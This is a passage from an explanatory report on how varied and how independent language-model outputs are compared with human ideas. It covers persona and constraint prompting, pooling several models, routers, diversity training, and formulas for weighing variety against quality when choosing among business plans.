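| Five from the same kind of prompt | 90% | 42% |
| Five from at least two kinds of prompt | 91% | 44% |

The last column compares the improvement from voting with the improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent. Mixing models nearly doubled that figure, while mixing prompts barely changed it. Even asking for an unconventional solution did not make failures more independent. Prompting a planner to vary its approach may therefore not change which problems it fails on.

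Groups from a single model were still right more often overall, probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests. A group's accuracy depends on the strength of its models as well as their independence, so adding a weak model to increase independence can make the result worse.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which complicates the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. The least correlated pair was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the most correlated pairs combined weak models. One reason for the different results may be that a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. The measures also differed, since Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program failed, while Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong option a model chose.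 For open-ended tasks such as planning, it is unclear whether better models have more or fewer errors in common.

### Testing a particular pair of models

Traits such as vendor and size predict shared errors only roughly, so it is better to test the models that will do the planning. A tester can collect questions with known answers about the company's industry, leaving out any whose answers the models could have read. One such question might be how long past supply contracts lasted. Each model answers alone, and the tester compares the number of questions two models both get wrong with the number expected by chance. If each is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, four shared errors would be expected by chance, so twelve would be a clear warning. Some of the excess may come from questions that anyone would find hard, so it helps to compare the models' answers with a few people's.

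The pair that matters most may be a planner and its evaluator. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of work that contains an undetected flaw by the share that independence would predict:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{flaw and missed})}{P(\text{flaw}) \times P(\text{evaluator misses an independently planted flaw})}$$

Suppose 30% of a planner's plans contain a serious flaw, and the evaluator misses 20% of the flaws that a person has planted in other plans. If the planner's and evaluator's errors were independent, 6% of the plans would get through with a flaw. If 15% do, $R$ is 2.5, which suggests that the evaluator tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes the planner makes. The test is fair only if the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

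Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models. This overrated models less accurate than the marking model, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the marking model's own. The effect was larger for models from the same developer. An evaluator from the same family as the planner is therefore a poor choice, but one from another developer still needs testing.

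The appliance maker might run two or three strong models from different developers and spend the rest of its effort gathering information that none of them has, such as interviews with former customers. If all the models recommend the same supplier, the director should find out what each recommendation relies on instead of counting how many agree. The planners also all read the same briefing, so another person should check it for errors and ambiguities that would mislead any model.

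### Choosing a model for each request

Which model produces the most varied answers also depends on the request. Liu and colleagues found that none of their 18 models was best overall, so they trained a router, a program that predicts which model will give the best set of answers to a request. It contains a small classifier for each model and picks the model whose classifier is most confident. They trained it on 700 requests from chatbot users and tested it on others from the same collection, with 50 answers to each request.

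| Model used | Score for variety and quality |
|---|---|
| A random model for each request | 18.1% |
| The best single model for all requests | 23.8% |
| The router's choice | 26.3% |
| The best model for each request, chosen in hindsight | 33.0% |

The router achieved about 27% of the possible improvement. Part of the remaining gap is probably luck, because the highest of 18 scores tends to include a favourable random error. Splitting the answers between the router's top two models raised the score only slightly, to 26.7%.

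The router did not transfer well. On a separate set of 92 questions, it scored 39.3%, compared with 38.6% for the best single model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using its top two models raised the score to 42.2%. With a prompt that asked for one answer at a time, the router trained on lists scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

Generating answers with the router took two to three times as long as with the best single model, mainly because the router often chose a larger model. Running every model and keeping the best set of answers requires no predictions, but it took up to 19 times as much computation as the router.

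A router makes sense for a service that handles thousands of similar requests. For a single menu, it is simpler to ask three or four models each for a list of one-sentence outlines and keep every distinct approach, whichever model wrote it.

### Training one model to give several kinds of answer

Developers can also train variety back into a model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which teaches one model to answer in six different ways. The prompts tell it only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, and it works out during training how the roles should differ. All six roles answer the same request, and answer $y_i$ receives the reward

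$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q(y_i) + \lambda_d\, g(y_i) \min_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j) + \text{penalties}$$

The first term rewards quality. The second rewards distance from the most similar of the other five answers, but only when the gate $g$ is 1. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that request, and 0 otherwise. The penalties discourage tricks such as switching languages or writing at great length. Without a role number, the model gives a single answer as usual.

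The results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off show how much the benefit depends on the task:

| Task | Vendi Score, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Varied requests from the NoveltyBench test | 2.36 → 4.19 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Hypotheses that explain a dataset | 1.91 → 4.91 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Ideas for a future research paper | 1.94 → 2.10 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

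The research-paper task is probably the closest to planning, and on that task variety barely rose and quality fell. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. With reasoning switched on, variety rose much more on most tasks and the average ability score improved slightly, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

Given the same role numbers, the trained model produced answers 77% farther apart than the untrained model did. Without the quality gate, when training rewarded only variety, the answers became even more varied, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

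These measures rely largely on embeddings, as does the training reward, so they may exaggerate the change in ideas. One example in the paper asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but four of them had "night" in the title, including *The Night Circus* and *The Midnight Library*. Its choice of titles seems to reflect a verbal habit as much as how well regarded the books are.

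Another approach is to train a model on people's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this on four small models and three large opinion surveys. The researchers measured how often two answers from the same model matched, and compared this with how often two people from the same demographic group gave the same answer. Before training, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Training on human solutions also reduced variety in two models that had written more varied programs than people did.

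Training on a small dataset can make a model repeat itself more. On a US survey, one model at first repeated answers about as often as people did. After a little training it repeated them 2.2 times as often as people, and the rate came back down only with more examples. Survey answers are also much easier to collect than plans. A company with forty old strategy papers has far too few to copy this method, and many of those papers may share the assumptions that its director wants to question.

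Both kinds of training require access to the model's weights, and neither is designed to make its errors independent.

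## How close the techniques come to human diversity

Most users cannot retrain a model, so they depend on prompts and on combining several models. Researchers disagree about how much human variety these methods restore. Dong and Yakura call the shortfall in their metaphor experiment a structural constraint, "not a score gap that better prompting might close". Terwiesch and colleagues, who worked with product ideas, conclude that several techniques come close to the human level. Some prompts recover only a little of human variety and others recover more, and the result also depends on the starting point.

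### Product ideas for students

Terwiesch and colleagues took their human ideas from a 2021 innovation challenge on an MBA course, before chatbots were in wide use. Fifty students separately proposed physical products for college students, and the researchers drew 200 of their ideas at random. GPT-4o did the same task with several kinds of prompt. The table's last column gives the share of the gap closed, with GPT-4o's plain lists as the untreated model.

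| Source of the ideas | Mean pairwise distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 | 100% |
| GPT-4o, a different persona in each session | 0.757 | 83% |
| GPT-4o, new solutions to needs the students had identified | 0.739 | 64% |
| GPT-4o, a different constraint in each session | 0.735 | 60% |
| GPT-4o, revised lists | 0.698 | 20% |
| GPT-4o, a different Shakespeare sonnet before each session | 0.686 | 7% |
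| GPT-4o, plain lists | 0.679 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 | −111% |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session with the same prompt | 0.452 | −241% |

Using personas reproduced most of the variety found among humans, but revising lists reproduced only a little. The results with sonnets show that adding random text to the prompt is not enough, since a sonnet contains nothing that would lead the model to propose a different product.

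The "bolder" agent did worse than no treatment. It took 100 finished ideas, told the model to make each one bolder, and then repeated the instruction. Many of the results ended up with the same features, particularly scents. One likely reason is that the model revised each idea separately and applied the same notion of boldness every time, whereas a model revising a list can compare the ideas with one another. A director who asks for a more ambitious version of each of five plans could get the same addition five times.

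In the technique based on students' needs, the model read 100 student ideas, wrote ten other solutions to the problem behind each, and kept one of the ten at random. This technique relies on people for the variety of problems, yet it scored slightly below personas. It suits a company whose staff can list many different problems but have little time to work on solutions.

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, taking 25 from each. The pool scored 0.763, and the difference from the students' score was not statistically significant. No single model did as well, although GPT-4 Turbo came close with 0.756.

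Their last test measured coverage by finding, for each of the 200 student ideas, the nearest idea in a growing pool of GPT-4o ideas. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 from its nearest GPT-4o idea in the larger pool, down from 0.762 in the smaller one.

The paper describes this as approaching human-level coverage, but the test had no human pool for comparison. A rough comparison is possible because the paper also reports that the shortest network linking all the students' ideas has an average link length of 0.481. An idea's nearest neighbour is never farther away than any idea it is linked to, so the typical student idea had another student idea within about 0.48. GPT-4o therefore needed 1,000 ideas to get, at best, as close to a student's idea as the nearest idea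 from another student. Generating more ideas can make up for some missing variety when each idea is one sentence long, but few directors would read 1,000 plans.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The share of the gap closed depends on which untreated model the comparison starts from. A different starting point can change the verdict on a technique without changing a single idea:

| Untreated model | Its score | Share closed by revised lists | Share closed by personas |
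|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain lists | 0.679 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-4 from 2023, plain lists | 0.585 | 60% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 | 77% | 95% |

The GPT-4 row is misleading because switching to GPT-4o with no special prompt already closes half of that gap. People who normally ask for a list can expect the gains in the first row, while those who open a fresh session for every idea can expect the gains in the last. For the second group, though, most of the gain from revised lists would come from asking for a list rather than from revising it.

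The result for the pool of four vendors' models depends even more on the baseline. The pool closes 89% of the gap to human diversity when the baseline is GPT-4o, which was not in the pool, 73% when it is the average of the four members, and only 41% when it is GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four. A user who already has the best model therefore gains little from adding the others, although nobody knows in advance which model will be best for a new task.

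The human score also varies between comparisons. When Terwiesch and colleagues compared the same kind of persona ideas with all 200 student ideas, the student ideas scored 0.779. The persona ideas fell short by 0.029 instead of 0.016, so the share of the gap they close drops from 83% to 71%. Each score also has a margin of error of about ±0.009. Because the gap is only 0.094, that margin alone can change a share by ten percentage points, so "most of the gap" is a safer summary than "83%".

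A third kind of percentage, a technique's score divided by the human score, makes the techniques look better than the other two do. By this measure, GPT-4o with personas reached 98% of the students' diversity, plain lists reached 88%, and even the near-identical ideas from separate sessions reached 58%.

### Metaphors from simulated people

The best-known figure from Dong and Yakura is a ratio of this last kind. They built a persona for each of their 644 participants from questionnaire answers on age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, political orientation, and use of AI. They then used each persona to generate one metaphor on each of the four topics the participant had written about: a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a bad film or television programme, and a messy room.

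Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool. As in the temperature test, a lower score means more variety.

| Who wrote the metaphors | Similarity to the average |
|---|---|
| People without AI | about 0.41 |
| People who wrote the metaphor and had AI help with the explanation | about 0.42 |
| People who received ideas from AI | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with personas | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with personas | 0.57 |
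| GPT-4o mini with personas | 0.70 |

Dong and Yakura report that Claude, the best of the three models, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI. This figure, $(1 - 0.56)/(1 - 0.41)$, is a share of the human score, not of the gap closed, so it cannot be compared with the 83% for personas in the product study. The share of the gap closed is unknown because the researchers never ran the models without personas. The simulated people did not match the diversity of real ones, but the experiment does not show how much the personas helped, if at all.

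Having personas work in languages other than English did help. In the human groups that could use AI, some non-native English speakers had worked in their own language. When the matching personas did the same and then translated their metaphors into English, Claude's score improved from 0.56 to 0.53 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.70 to 0.61. Among people working without AI, non-native speakers also produced more varied metaphors than native speakers (0.40 compared with 0.42). A planner could likewise draft outlines in several languages at little extra cost.

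### Similar answers from different developers' models

The success of the four-vendor pool is surprising because Wenger and Kenett found in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026) that models resemble one another far more than people do. Their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 102 people with seven models from different developers on three tests: the Alternative Uses Task, a chain of up to 20 words in which each was the next to come to mind, and a list of ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

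| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Part of the gap on the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only single-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap but left a clear difference.

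The same study also tested general instructions meant to widen the models' answers. Telling the models to think imaginatively raised the distance on the first test from 0.459 to 0.503, closing 16% of the gap. A stronger version, which asked for bold answers and promised 200 dollars for the highest score, raised it to 0.576, closing 42%. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal closed 12%. Giving every model the same instruction gives them no reason to differ from each other, so these results are weak evidence about prompts that vary from session to session.

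In a separate comparison, answers from unrelated models were hardly farther apart than answers from five Llama models (0.445 compared with 0.441). This is compatible with the success of the pooled product ideas. Wenger and Kenett turned each model's whole list into one embedding, so two long lists look alike when they share most of their entries, but a pool can still benefit from the few entries they don't share.

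The benefit of pooling models may be shrinking. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests from real chatbot users, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The study used one answer per model and did not control for length, so longer lists in a shared format might explain some of the larger fall. Still, the four models in the product pool date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is worth checking whether pooling today's models still brings a gain.

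### Research ideas compared with published papers

Research ideas are more like plans than metaphors or lists of uses are, because each has a reason and a method. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from nine models with those in 11,683 published papers on machine learning and natural science. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. A model then proposed a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those works. An AI labeller sorted the human and AI ideas into seven categories of motivation and seven of contribution. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

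The published figures for how evenly the ideas fall into categories convert directly into effective numbers:

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of reasons, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |
| Ideas motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose method is to combine existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

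Given several papers, the models often proposed integrating them, a pattern that a reader would be unlikely to notice from any single idea. In a closer analysis of two of the models, 34.2% of ideas consisted mainly of integrating one thing with another, compared with 2.35% of human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing part of an existing method (9.13% compared with 0.92%).

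Neither step-by-step reasoning nor information from the full papers helped. Turning on reasoning reduced the effective number of reasons from 3.6 to 2.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 3.8 to 3.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the same two models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved slightly farther from the human distribution.

The comparison favours the humans in some ways. Peer reviewers had already selected the published ideas, and Chen and colleagues worked backwards from each one to choose the earlier papers. The prompt also asked models to find gaps across the papers, which encourages proposals that connect them, although the preference for such proposals persisted with other wordings. The study tested no personas or constraints, so it measures the gap a technique would have to close, but not how much of that gap any technique can close.

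### Why the studies disagree

The choice of personas is the best-supported explanation, because Terwiesch and colleagues varied it while keeping the model, task and measure fixed. The table shows what share of the gap each set of personas or constraints closed, measured against all 200 student ideas.

| Personas | Share | Constraints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical business students | 12% | Mild, such as coming in several colours | 47% |
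| Wealthy professionals | 52% | Practical, such as being stackable | 18% |
| Students with varied lives | 71% | Demanding, such as being safe to eat | 56% |
| Unusual real people, such as a falconer | 63% | Extreme, such as fitting in a walnut shell | 82% |
| Outlandish, such as a time traveller | 45% | Impossible, such as running on happiness | 60% |

The results for the business students alone would suggest that personas barely work. The personas in the metaphor experiment described real people but contained mostly demographic facts. One sample prompt describes a 31-year-old White man with a graduate degree, an income of $30,000 to $39,000 and a place at 4 on a ten-point social ladder. None of these details suggests what a boring class might be like. The researchers turned only one item, native language, into a different way of working, and this raised variety.

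The task probably matters too, because the metaphor topics asked people to remember a particular class or meal, and a persona has no such memories. The failure of random personas in the business proposals of Boussioux and colleagues fits this pattern, and it holds on all three embedding measures that Terwiesch and colleagues applied. The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of the task from that of the personas, because no study used the same personas on both kinds of task.

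The number of ideas per session also affects the results. Dong and Yakura took one metaphor per persona on each topic, so their pools reflect only the variation between sessions. In the product study, each persona wrote 100 ideas, and a random sample of 100 contains about five from each of the 20 sessions. This difference could explain part of the disagreement, given how little single ideas from identical sessions varied. It doesn't explain all of it, because in the fitness experiment by Deng and colleagues, the first ideas of ten ordinary personas were about as varied as those of ten people.

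Revised lists closed 60% of the gap for fitness ideas but only 20% for student products, partly because the untreated models worked differently. The one in the fitness experiment wrote its ideas one at a time, while the one in the product study already wrote lists, which gave it part of the benefit.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, and a little algebra shows how much. Terwiesch and colleagues averaged the similarity $s$ over pairs of ideas. Dong and Yakura compared each idea with the centroid, or average, of all the others. If the embeddings have length 1, the centroid of a large pool has a length of about $\sqrt{s}$, so

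$$\text{similarity to the centroid} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s}} = \sqrt{s}$$

The approximation works well on the ideas for student products, which have been scored both ways. Pairwise similarities of 0.221 for students and 0.414 for GPT-4 predict centroid scores of 0.47 and 0.64, and the actual scores were 0.466 and 0.650. Converted the other way, the metaphor scores of 0.41 and 0.56 become pairwise similarities of about 0.17 and 0.31. Claude's metaphors therefore had about 83% of the human diversity on the pairwise measure, compared with 75% on the centroid measure. Personas in the product study reached 98% on the pairwise measure, so the choice of formula explains about a third of the difference between 75% and 98%.

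Differences in wording explain only a small part of the diversity gap between student and GPT-4 ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues had another model rewrite all of these ideas in one style, and 80% to 90% of the gap remained. They did not repeat this for the persona ideas, so some of the diversity gained from personas could still come from more varied phrasing.

A more serious weakness is that a pool can be as spread out as people's ideas and contain quite different ones. The outlandish personas moved GPT-4o's ideas away from the students', but the ideas then clustered in areas that few students had explored. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI research proposals $A$ with human papers $H$, avoids this problem by scoring the match in both directions. With $J(h,a)$ as the share of their combined citations that a paper and a proposal have in common, it computes

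$$J_{A \to H} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{h \in H} J(h,a), \qquad J_{H \to A} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\max_{a \in A} J(h,a)$$

Proposals from one narrow area of a field can score well on the first average, because each resembles some human paper. They score badly on the second, which measures how well the proposals cover the set of human papers, because most of those papers resemble none of the proposals.

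The choice of model changes the size of the gap but probably not the conclusion. With the same personas, GPT-4o mini did far worse than Claude. In the product study, scores for plain lists ranged from 0.495 for o3-mini, which kept returning to desk organisers, to 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo. In the fitness experiment, two newer models reached roughly the human number of combinations. This is evidence against explaining the metaphor results by an inability of newer models to use personas. It is also evidence against calling the shortfall a structural constraint, because prompts removed it in at least one task, on the measure used there.

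Finally, people and models rarely got the same help. The students were not given personas, constraints or instructions to revise, and the crowd workers who took the creativity tests were not promised 200 dollars for bold answers. These human scores therefore show what people do unaided and are not an upper limit. Deng and colleagues are an exception, but the draft-and-revise procedure they gave people did not raise variety. In the metaphor experiment, people and models with personas were both told to be surprising and avoid clichés, so different instructions are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

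### From short ideas to plans with dependent steps

The direction of these findings probably carries over to company plans, but the percentages do not. The product ideas were 40 to 80 words long, and each metaphor was a sentence with a short explanation. But in a plan, the choice of strategy determines much of what follows. For example, a decision to supply supermarkets affects the factory, contracts, budget and staff.

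This dependence changes what a variety score means. If a plan consists of a strategy $S$ and later steps $D_1, \dots, D_k$, its total entropy is

$$H(S, D_1, \dots, D_k) = H(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} H(D_i \mid S, D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

Each term after the first is the uncertainty that remains about a step once the earlier choices are known. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, so the effective number of plans is the product of one factor for the strategy and one for each later step. If a planner has an effective number of 1.5 strategies and each of ten later steps contributes another factor of 1.5, the effective number of plans is $1.5^{11}$, or about 86, although the director would see hardly more than one strategy. If the strategy determines every later step, the other factors are all 1 and the effective number of plans is 1.5.

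A technique could therefore close most of the gap in the full text of plans by varying suppliers, dates and slogans, without narrowing the gap in strategy. Where later steps follow closely from the first choice, a persona or constraint that changes the strategy changes the whole plan, so personas and constraints are better candidates for planning than a request to make finished plans bolder.

Planners may also propose similar plans because they depend on the same briefing. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, models wrote research ideas from a set of eight papers. In 79.3% of the ideas, one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts (the motivation, core idea, approach and validation), and in 39.5% a single paper led in all four. Even when the researchers shuffled the order, the paper listed first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence,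 while an equal share would have been 12.5%. Several sessions that read the same briefing in the same order may therefore build their entire plans around its first item. Shuffling the briefing for each session is easy and may help, though the study did not test it as a way to vary plans.

A planner can also start with an unusual outline and return to the usual strategy as it fills in the details. In a hypothetical case where it has a 10% chance of doing so at each of five steps, 41% of unusual outlines would become ordinary plans. A user can measure the real rate by having someone count the different approaches in the outlines and again in the finished plans.

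Studies of longer documents give some reason for caution. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 funded awards from two US research agencies between 2021 and 2025. The analysis linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeat earlier projects. This finding does not measure what an AI planner would produce alone, because people wrote the proposals with AI help. Researchers who rely on AI may also differ from those who do not. The physics plans described at the start also overlapped heavily, but that study had no human plans for comparison.

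The human baseline would also be different. Fifty students working separately, or 644 strangers, probably vary more than five managers who have run the same company together for years. A planner with personas might vary less than the students and still propose something none of the managers had considered. The appliance company's director can check this during the blind count used to test a menu by also noting which approaches appear only in the managers' outlines or only in the planner's.

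## Weighing variety against quality when assembling the menu

An approach that appears in only one person's or one planner's outlines makes a menu more varied, but it may be worse than the plans already there. Adding it helps only if it improves the menu's best plan or shows the director a possibility worth knowing about. How much the best plan improves depends on how far average quality falls, how independent the plans become, and how well the evaluator can pick out the best one.

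### What variety is worth in quality

Suppose the quality of each of $k$ plans follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The quality of plan $i$ is then

$$q_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

Here $Z$ is luck that all the plans share, such as whether former customers would pay more, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck that affects only plan $i$. Choosing between plans cannot change the shared part, so the expected quality of the best plan is

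$$E[\max_i q_i] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For five plans, $e_5$ is about 1.16.

Suppose plans are scored out of 10, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the best of five has an expected quality of 6.52. If $\rho$ is 0.2, it is 7.04. The extra variety therefore adds 0.52 points, or $0.52\sigma$ for any standard deviation $\sigma$. If the technique that produced it lowers the average to 5.7, the expected best is 6.74, still an improvement. If the average falls to 5.3, the expected best is 6.34, and the director would do better with five similar plans.

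A technique can also be worth using because it makes plans more extreme. At $\rho = 0.2$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.5 points adds another 0.52 points to the expected score of the best plan, as long as the director can recognise and discard the failures.

The formula uses the correlation between the plans' qualities, and plans that read very differently can still succeed or fail together. Terwiesch and colleagues asked about 20 college-age people how likely they would be to buy each of 400 products, half of them students' ideas and half GPT-4's. The students' ideas were far more varied in content, but their quality varied about as much as GPT-4's and was lower on average. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's with a plain prompt, and 49.3% when the prompt included six successful past ideas. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the best 40 ideas, so the students' greater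 variety did not make up for their lower average.

### Evaluators who cannot spot the best plan

The formula assumes that the evaluator always recognises the best plan. If the scores contain independent random errors with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected quality of the plan with the highest score is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(1-\rho)+\tau^2}}\;e_k$$

The table shows how far the chosen plan exceeds the average of the five, again with $\sigma$ at 1 point:

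| Standard deviation of scoring errors | Similar plans ($\rho=0.8$) | Varied plans ($\rho=0.2$) | Fall in average quality that variety can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Small errors by the evaluator slightly increase the value of variety, because they hide the small differences between similar plans more than the large differences between varied ones. Larger errors reduce that value, and an evaluator who chooses at random gains nothing from variety.

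The table may overstate the benefit of variety because it assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate on both menus. Two premium ranges are easier to compare than a premium range and a supermarket contract. If the errors are 0.5 points on the similar menu and 2 points on the varied one, the gains are 0.35 and 0.42, so variety can offset a fall in quality of only about 0.08 points. In that case, improving the evaluator may help more than adding another planner.

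### Counting only acceptable plans

Many measures of variety give a planner credit for bad plans, even gibberish. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed counting only distinct outputs that are good enough. With $K$ outputs, the simplest version is

$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct acceptable outputs}}{K}$$

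Researchers had models write 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results. They compared several Llama models at different stages of training.

Models trained on human preferences had higher effective diversity than models trained only on example answers, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at acceptable programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more, which is consistent with other evidence that such training narrows a model's answers. They still had higher effective diversity overall because far more of their programs worked.

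The result depends on a low bar for programs, which only had to run, and on an AI judge for stories, which may have preferred the familiar style that preference training encourages. One of the study's formulas can also overstate diversity, because it compares outputs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. If five of ten programs work but are identical and the other five crash, that formula gives a diversity of 56%. The simple count gives 10%, which better describes a set with one usable idea.

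A softer alternative is to add up the quality of the distinct answers, as Liu and colleagues did, but this lets many mediocre answers outweigh a few good ones. On requests from chatbot users, the best single model by this measure was one of the smallest, with a billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 2.9, while a randomly chosen model gave 27.8, with an average of 3.6. This measure suits a large pool that someone will filter later. For a menu of five plans, setting a minimum standard and counting the plans that meet it is better.

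### Mixing models or repeating the strongest one

Using several models usually means using some that are weaker than the best. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety is worth it. In the Mixture-of-Agents method, several models answer a request and another model blends their answers into one. The paper compared blending answers from six different models with blending six answers from the strongest model.

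On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's, blending repeated answers from one model won 65.7% of comparisons, while blending answers from six models won 59.1%. Some of the six were weak, with individual win rates ranging from 25.4% to 53.1%. Across about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on three other tests, both quality and variety improved the blended answer, but raising average quality by one standard deviation helped 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as raising variety by one standard deviation.

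Mixing models worked better when they were about equally strong. Starting from a blend of 30 answers from one model, adding a second model of similar accuracy raised the score on a general-knowledge test by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points. When questions came from three subjects and each model was best at one of them, two mixtures beat the best all-round model, but only by 0.2 and 0.4 points.

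Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, replied that blending wastes variety because it averages good answers with bad ones. They measure an evaluator's skill $s$ on a scale from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Let $M$ be the average quality of the mixed set, $O$ the expected quality of its best answer, and $\mu_{\text{best}}$ the average quality of the strongest model's answers. Mixing pays if

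$$s > s^* = \frac{\mu_{\text{best}} - M}{O - M}$$

For example, suppose the strongest model's plans average 7, the mixed plans average 6.4 and the best mixed plan is expected to score 7.9. Then $s^* = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4$, so mixing is worthwhile only if the evaluator's choices are at least 40% of the way from random to perfect. The formula assumes that repeated answers from one model are equally good. If they vary in quality, the evaluator can also improve results by choosing among them, which raises the threshold for mixing.

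The tests covered 42 tasks, including policy questions and negotiations. The table shows how often each arrangement beat a single answer from Claude Opus. The original judges had helped choose the answers, so the results in the last column, which come from two judges that had not, are more reliable.

| Arrangement | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges choose | 81.0% | 61.1% |
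| Three answers from Claude Opus, judges choose | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| The three different models, majority vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| The three different models, blended | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Choosing was clearly better than blending. The experiment is weaker evidence for variety, because Claude Opus was the only model the researchers repeated. The judges may have preferred answers from GPT-5.4 or Gemini, in which case repeating one of those models might have done as well.

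In another arrangement, the much weaker Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, and the success rate rose to 92.9% with the original judges and 72.6% with the independent ones. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to identify. But the gain may have come from removing GPT-5.4, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. This result is not a good reason to put weak plans on a menu, where they can make the favourite look better than it is.

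The judges also disagreed about which varied answers were best. Their agreement was 0.095, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.667 when all the answers came from Claude Opus. Part of that gap is probably because the judges found the Opus answers about equally good, but it still supports the concern that varied plans are harder to compare.

Other replies from 2026 also found that the strength of the models matters. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave a model 200 factual questions along with other models' answers:

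| What the model saw | Accuracy with weaker helpers | Accuracy with stronger helpers |
|---|---|---|
| No other answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Answers from three models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The model was less accurate with three weaker helpers than with no help. With stronger helpers, accuracy rose by 15.5 points, of which 8.8 came from seeing one good answer and 6.7 from seeing two more. Compared with seeing one answer repeated three times, seeing different answers raised accuracy by only 3.3 points. Anyone who reports that variety helped should therefore say what they compared it with.

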